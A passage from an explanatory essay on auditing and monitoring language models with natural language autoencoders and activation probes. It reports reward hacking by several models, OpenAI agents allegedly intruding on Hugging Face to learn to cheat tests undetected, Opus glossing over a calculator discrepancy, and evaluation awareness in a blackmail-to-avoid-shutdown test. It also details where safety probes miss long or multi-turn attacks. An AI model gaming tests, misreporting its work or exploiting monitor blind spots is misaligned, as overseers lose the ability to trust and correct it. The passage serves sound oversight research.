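4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average rebuilding error, $\|h - R(z)\|^2$.

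The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the saved activation as its target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller reconstruction error.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is R² for the rebuilt activations. Their finished NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

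A description can have a low error without being true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the score improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The descriptions therefore begin as another model's guesses about what matters in a text.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

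Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

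Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply and almost never other foreign languages. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers untranslated, then searched the data and found such examples. This is strong confirmation because it doesn't depend on the descriptions being accurate.

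In another case, a faulty calculator returned 492 instead of the correct sum, 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features contribute to an output, also showed that an earlier calculation contributed more to its answer than the calculator's result did.

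Evaluation awareness is harder to check because there is no record of what the model believed. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it declined without mentioning a test, but one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure such awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader check the descriptions of those tokens for references to a test. One reference was enough to count the model as aware in that conversation. By this measure, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Opus was aware in 16% of tests for destructive coding and on 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

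These percentages depend heavily on the rule. If the 50 descriptions were independent and each had a chance $p$ of mentioning a test, the rate would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

A rate of 26% would then require only 0.6% of descriptions to mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure is useful for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is in a test. It can also miss a model's awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, and even descriptions of tokens next to those written statements didn't mention it.

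The researchers checked the measure in three ways. It was higher on most tests than in real use. It rose when they added a direction representing testing to the model's activations and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote 11 sets of test prompts to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

They conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. But real conversations and realistic rewrites also differ from tests in style, so two of the checks can't distinguish a belief that the model is being tested from a response to artificial prompts. Subtracting the direction is a better check because the prompt stays the same, but the direction might represent how artificial the prompt seems.

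### Invented detail

NLA descriptions are fluent, but many of their details are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had read, and found that claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, one description cited a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this test can't reliably identify individual errors.

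Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. The descriptions were still useful, since a judge that saw only a description correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs by the same method, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.

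A false description can lead to a good reconstruction because the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a text about King Jungjong" for every passage on Korean history. The reconstructor learns to treat these words as a sign of Korean history, and rebuilds the activation well even when the passage never mentions the king. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can be enough to identify an activation without truthfully explaining what the activation does. Similarly, a verbalizer might write "safety evaluation" for any contrived story, whether or not the model suspects a test.

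The text doesn't record whether the model suspected a test, so checking descriptions of its activations against the text can't settle the question. Editing the descriptions can help. In a toy experiment, Opus was supposed to give an odd number, but its system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did when its activations were changed at random. This suggests that the description had captured something the model used, although the original behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

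In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on questions with known answers, using the small model Qwen3-8B. For almost every phrasing they tried, Qwen identified a writer's native language, age group or historical period better from the descriptions than from the text. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. Training for longer on reconstruction alone continued to improve reconstruction but made some results worse, including those for historical period.

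They also tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their changes to the method made the descriptions much better at this, perhaps because activations contain little information about what a model would have done without the hint. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would behave differently outside a test faces a similar problem.

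### One question or many

A probe can detect only what its labels define. Researchers would have been unlikely to train one to detect whether Opus took an English-speaking user to be secretly Russian, but that possibility appeared unprompted in the NLA's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI auditors examine a model trained to have a hidden motive, without giving them its training data. Auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

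A probe is much easier to score than a description, because researchers can compare its readings with labels and calculate an AUROC. For a description, somebody first has to decide what counts as a reference to a test. Two researchers agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of 186 descriptions, but they were agreeing about the wording, which doesn't show whether the model suspected anything. Descriptions also take more compute, since each one takes about 500 tokens to write, while a linear probe needs only a weighted sum. This makes probes far more practical for monitoring every conversation.

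An activation oracle falls between the two, since auditors can ask it any question, but the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10%. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, the best oracle readout had a median AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.580 for the same model without oracle training.

Auditors can use descriptions to find a hypothesis, then test it with a probe on many labelled conversations, including some where the prompt's style and the model's situation don't match. Donnelly and colleagues didn't try an NLA on their model, but doing so could help test the descriptions themselves. Researchers could check whether the descriptions mention a test more often when the model goes on to signal one with its § symbol.

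## Probes at work in Gemini, and what certifying a belief would require

Google has put probes into the public versions of Gemini to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes only have to sort requests, and people can check whether the sorting is right, but the probes don't have to establish what Gemini believes.

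### Attackers, defenders and very long prompts

Each probe scores a user's request before Gemini answers it. Telling attacks from harmless requests is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" counts as an attack (SQL injection is a way of breaking into databases), while a request to explain how hackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 counts as harmless. Security experts labelled short examples of both kinds.

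Screening every request with a second language model as capable as Gemini could double the running cost. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini computes anyway. Kramár and colleagues took the activations from a layer halfway through the model and trained their probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long.

But users sometimes paste in whole codebases, so the researchers added public code to requests until the prompts approached a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these prompts.

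A toy example shows why. Suppose a probe scores each token of an attack at about 4 and every other token at about −1, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The attack is ten tokens long. A short prompt contains ten other tokens, and a long one about 900,000. The probe can combine the token scores in several ways, with roughly these results:

| How the probe combines scores | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless prompt |
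|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average weighted by attention | 4.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest single token | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Highest average over ten tokens in a row | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The second row shows an attention probe, which learns to give relevant tokens more weight. Here each attack token gets 150 times the weight of any other token, so the attack has 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 0.2% in the long one. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

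Scoring a prompt by its highest-scoring token finds the attack however long the prompt is. But among 900,000 harmless tokens, some will score high by chance. A cutoff of 2 would flag about 3% of harmless 20-token prompts and practically every harmless 900,000-token prompt. The researchers tried three such probes, which they call MultiMax. The probes caught more than 99% of long attacks but flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

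The design they selected takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. Random noise partly cancels out over ten tokens, but an attack can still fill most of a stretch that short.

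The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. The best did about as well as their own. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked. It cut the share of long attacks the probe missed to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

### Error rates on unfamiliar prompts

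Every test set differed in some way from the training data. For example, the ordinary requests used for training came from one Google service and those used for testing from another. The last column shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when instructed to classify the prompt.

| Test prompts | Linear probe, plain average | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
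| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
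| **Weighted total** | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The selected probe mostly solves the problem of length. It still misses a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns, perhaps because only 41 training examples were of this kind. All methods also miss some disguised attacks, which count towards the total.

Some of these rates are imprecise. The published false-alarm rates for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test probably included only 61 conversations. Seven false alarms in 61 conversations are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 22%.

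The linear probe is also a weak baseline. On 12 other classification tasks, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. They attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for larger probes. With better settings, a plain average would still dilute the signal from a short attack, but the results in the other rows might have improved. The new designs also matter less when training and test data are similar. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the attention probe scored 0.94 and logistic regression 0.93.

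Kramár and colleagues say that their probes perform better than language models. By the weighted error total, the selected probe beats the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.7%) but not Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.2%), although the uncertainty is large. They report weighting false alarms by 50 on ordinary requests and by 2 on harmless security prompts, and missed attacks by 5. But the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's total would be 4.2% and Flash's 3.1%.

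A total can also hide a serious failure. The linear probe's 6.2% doesn't sound terrible for a monitor that misses nearly every long attack.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

The researchers got better results by combining the probe with Flash. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is very low and as an attack if the score is very high, and sends only the cases in between to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives both 3% and 8% as the share of requests that the best setting sent to Flash.

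A probe and a language model together can make fewer errors than either alone if the probe is reliable when it is confident. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, the probe is confident about 920 and gets 9 of them wrong. It also gets 32 of the other 80 wrong, for a total of 41 errors. The language model makes 22 errors on the 920 and 8 on the 80, for a total of 30. If the system uses the probe for the 920 and the language model for the 80, it makes 17 errors. In the real experiment, the confidence intervals overlapped for most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

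A single probe can also serve as both stages. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary linear probe and add further terms only when its probability is close to 0.5. The first extra term uses products of pairs of activation values, the next uses products of three, and so on. They tested this probe on harmful prompts with four models of up to 30 billion parameters. It matched or beat small neural networks of the same size, and when it stopped early on clear cases, it used little more compute than the linear probe alone.

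This research led to Google's deployment, but the error rates come from test sets. Live requests may contain a different mix of subjects, lengths and attacks, so the error rates in deployment could be higher or lower.

### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

A monitor can also track what a model does. A model is reward hacking when it scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying the answer key. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on a test.

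Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts when it ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. Its examples include copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem, but also reasoning about hidden tests, so a stricter definition might give lower rates.

To find an internal signal, the researchers wrote simple examples of code and used the difference between average activations as a direction. They then searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an image-converting program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a target.

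Goodfire reports that probes for this signal caught cases that language models missed when monitoring the written reasoning, and that the probes also worked well outside their training data. A developer could use the probes to pause a run when they detect the signal, or to find and fix tasks that are impossible to complete honestly.

The company sells interpretability tools, so it has a financial interest in these results. OpenAI considered buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Independent tests on the same models would make the findings more convincing.

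Goodfire's title makes a stronger claim than a monitor requires. The passages about speed tests show that the direction responds to descriptions of cheating, but not that a model believes it is cheating when it triggers the alarm. A model writing an essay about exam fraud might trigger it too.

### Why a monitor can work without detecting a belief

Developers can check whether a monitor's alarm was right without determining what the model knows. An expert can read a request and decide whether it asks for an attack, and an engineer can check whether an agent opened the answer key. With enough of these judgments, developers can measure how often the monitor errs and choose a cutoff based on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

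The monitor can also work without reading anything that the model uses. If Google's probe responded to the vocabulary of hacking manuals instead of to malicious intent, it couldn't support a claim that Gemini recognises the user's intent, but it would still work as a monitor for as long as attackers used that vocabulary.

A false alarm can usually be corrected by having a second model or a person check the conversation. But someone who relies on a mistaken certificate of belief might release a model or leave it unsupervised, and the harm might be done before anyone finds the error.

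### A certificate for the date

Suppose an operator wants a certificate stating that "this model takes the date to be December 2026". As worded, it would expire within the month. The operator really wants to know that the model will adopt whatever date its system prompt gives. An honest certificate might look like this, with invented details:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model takes the current month to be the one stated in its system prompt |
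| Model | One exact set of weights, at a stated numerical precision, with a stated system prompt |
| Probe | Its fitted weights, layer 20, last token of the user's message |
| Range of prompts | English conversations of up to 8,000 tokens about ages, deadlines and documents, including some with conflicting dates |
| Error rate | No errors in 3,000 independent tests, so at most 0.1% at 95% confidence |
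| Evidence of use | Swapping the probe's direction between two conversations changes calculated ages and deadlines as predicted, while equally large swaps along other directions do not |
| Void if | The weights, precision or system prompt change, or conversations fall outside the tested range |

The conflicting dates are meant to separate the date in the prompt from other clues, and the equally large swaps are meant to rule out general disruption.

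The error rate is the hardest entry to fill in. The probe errs when its reading differs from the date the model assumes, and nobody has an independent record of that date, just as nobody can be certain that a planted fact became a belief. The best substitute is the date implied by the model's answers to questions about ages and deadlines, but an operator could learn that date from the answers without the probe. The probe adds information only in conversations where nothing in the model's output depends on the date, and nobody can check its reading there.

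No study of dates has yet filled in the whole table. Researchers have evidence that OLMo2 uses date information, but only for the year mentioned in a sentence. They can read calendar dates accurately from Gemma 2 2B, but have no evidence that the model uses them.

### What 3,000 tests without an error can show

Even with reliable labels, a perfect test score leaves room for errors. If a probe errs with probability $p$ on each conversation, the chance of no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

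$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

So the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or one conversation in 1,000. After $n$ tests without an error, the limit is about $3/n$, so the auditor would need about 300,000 such tests to bring it down to one in 100,000. A single error in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 0.16%.

The same calculation applies to Kramár and colleagues' attention probe, which raised no false alarms on 812 harmless long prompts. If those prompts were independent, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.37%. That limit is low, but the probe also missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts, so a certificate needs a separate limit for each kind of error.

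Test conversations can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the auditor makes 3,000 of them by putting 100 names into each of 30 templates, and whether the probe errs depends only on the template. The auditor then has only 30 independent tests, so the limit is 9.5%.

Picking a probe because it passed the test can also invalidate the limit. A probe with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If an auditor tries 100 such probes and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly pass. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starting points, but chose among them using separate validation data before measuring the error on the test sets.

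The limit also applies only to conversations drawn from the same source as the tests. Testing the attention probe on more short prompts would not have shown how it behaves on a million tokens. For a belief about the date, the equivalent untested case might be a conversation that continues past midnight on New Year's Eve, or one in which the user pastes in ten years of email.

### A hundred false alarms for each true one

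Rare targets cause a different problem. Take a probe that detects 99% of the conversations containing something and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. It might look for a model that has assumed the wrong year. In a million conversations, the results depend on how common the target is:

| Conversations that contain it | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
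| Half | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

In the last row, there are about 100 false alarms for each true one, although the probe itself hasn't changed. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.01$$

If reward hacking occurs in at least half of attempts, as Goodfire found on its benchmarks, most alarms from such a probe would be right. Cyberattacks are presumably much rarer. If one in 10,000 short requests to Gemini were an attack, the selected probe would raise about 77 false alarms for each attack it caught, based on its error rates on short prompts. This helps explain why Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests so heavily.

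A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Passing the 10,098 alarms in the last row to a second detector with the same error rates would then leave 98 true alarms and about 100 false ones. But two probes fitted on the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes.

The alternative is a better probe. If the target occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be right. By the $3/n$ rule, showing a rate this low takes about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm.

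The negative results in the last row are much more reliable. Only about one conversation in a million would contain the target without triggering the alarm. But that figure is low mostly because the target is rare. Even without a probe, calling every conversation clean would be right 99.99% of the time.

### After the model changes

Developers update their models often, and probe scores can fall after further training. A certificate for one version therefore shouldn't carry over to the next without new tests.

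Qu (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. Qu built a monitor on an early version of a coding model without using any model-written examples of reward hacking. The monitor condenses the activations over a response into a few quantities and tracks how they change. Reinforcement learning then made reward hacking more common in a later version, and the unchanged monitor still detected and located it. Developers need monitors that keep working in this way when a model changes repeatedly during training. But a monitor that still works after one kind of training on a coding model might fail after another, so it still needs to be tested after each update.

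A sensible first step is to run the frozen probe on the old test conversations with the new model. If the probe still ranks the conversations as well as before but its false alarm rate has changed, a new cutoff may be enough. If the ranking is worse, the auditor can refit the probe, but then needs fresh test conversations because the old ones influenced the decision to refit. To certify a belief, the auditor also has to repeat the swaps, because the new model may still hold the information in a form the probe can read but no longer use it.

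The labels may also need updating when the model changes. An expert's judgment that a request is an attack still holds, but the date the model assumes in a given conversation may change. The auditor therefore has to ask the new model all the questions about ages and deadlines again.

Detecting a small change takes many tests. If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.5%, the expected number of false alarms in 1,000 harmless conversations rises from 10 to 15, a difference that chance alone often causes. In 10,000 conversations, the expected number rises from 100 to 150, and chance would rarely cause a difference that large.

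### Access for outside auditors

An outside auditor can't train a probe through an ordinary chat window, because training one requires access to the model's internal activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) found that most external assessments use only inputs and outputs. It also lists the security risks of deeper access, including theft of the model.

The auditor may not need to have the model's weights. A linear probe for activations of 8,192 numbers is only 8,193 numbers, so an auditor could give the probe to the company and get back scores. The company would also have to run the auditor's code for fitting the probe and swapping activations. The auditor would need some assurance that the company had used the model it offers to customers.

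Auditors could also work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and how well it aligns its models. Transluce will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

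OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the assessors "employee-like access", but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the assessors had narrow remits and couldn't read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. The most important access for certifying a belief is permission to read and change activations in the deployed model.

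OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. From 2 August 2026, European Union regulators were due to have the power to demand access to general-purpose AI models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Such access could make a probe audit possible, but someone would still have to decide what error rate or evidence of use would be enough. It is unclear whether any regulator or standards body would accept a probe's reading as evidence of what a model believes.
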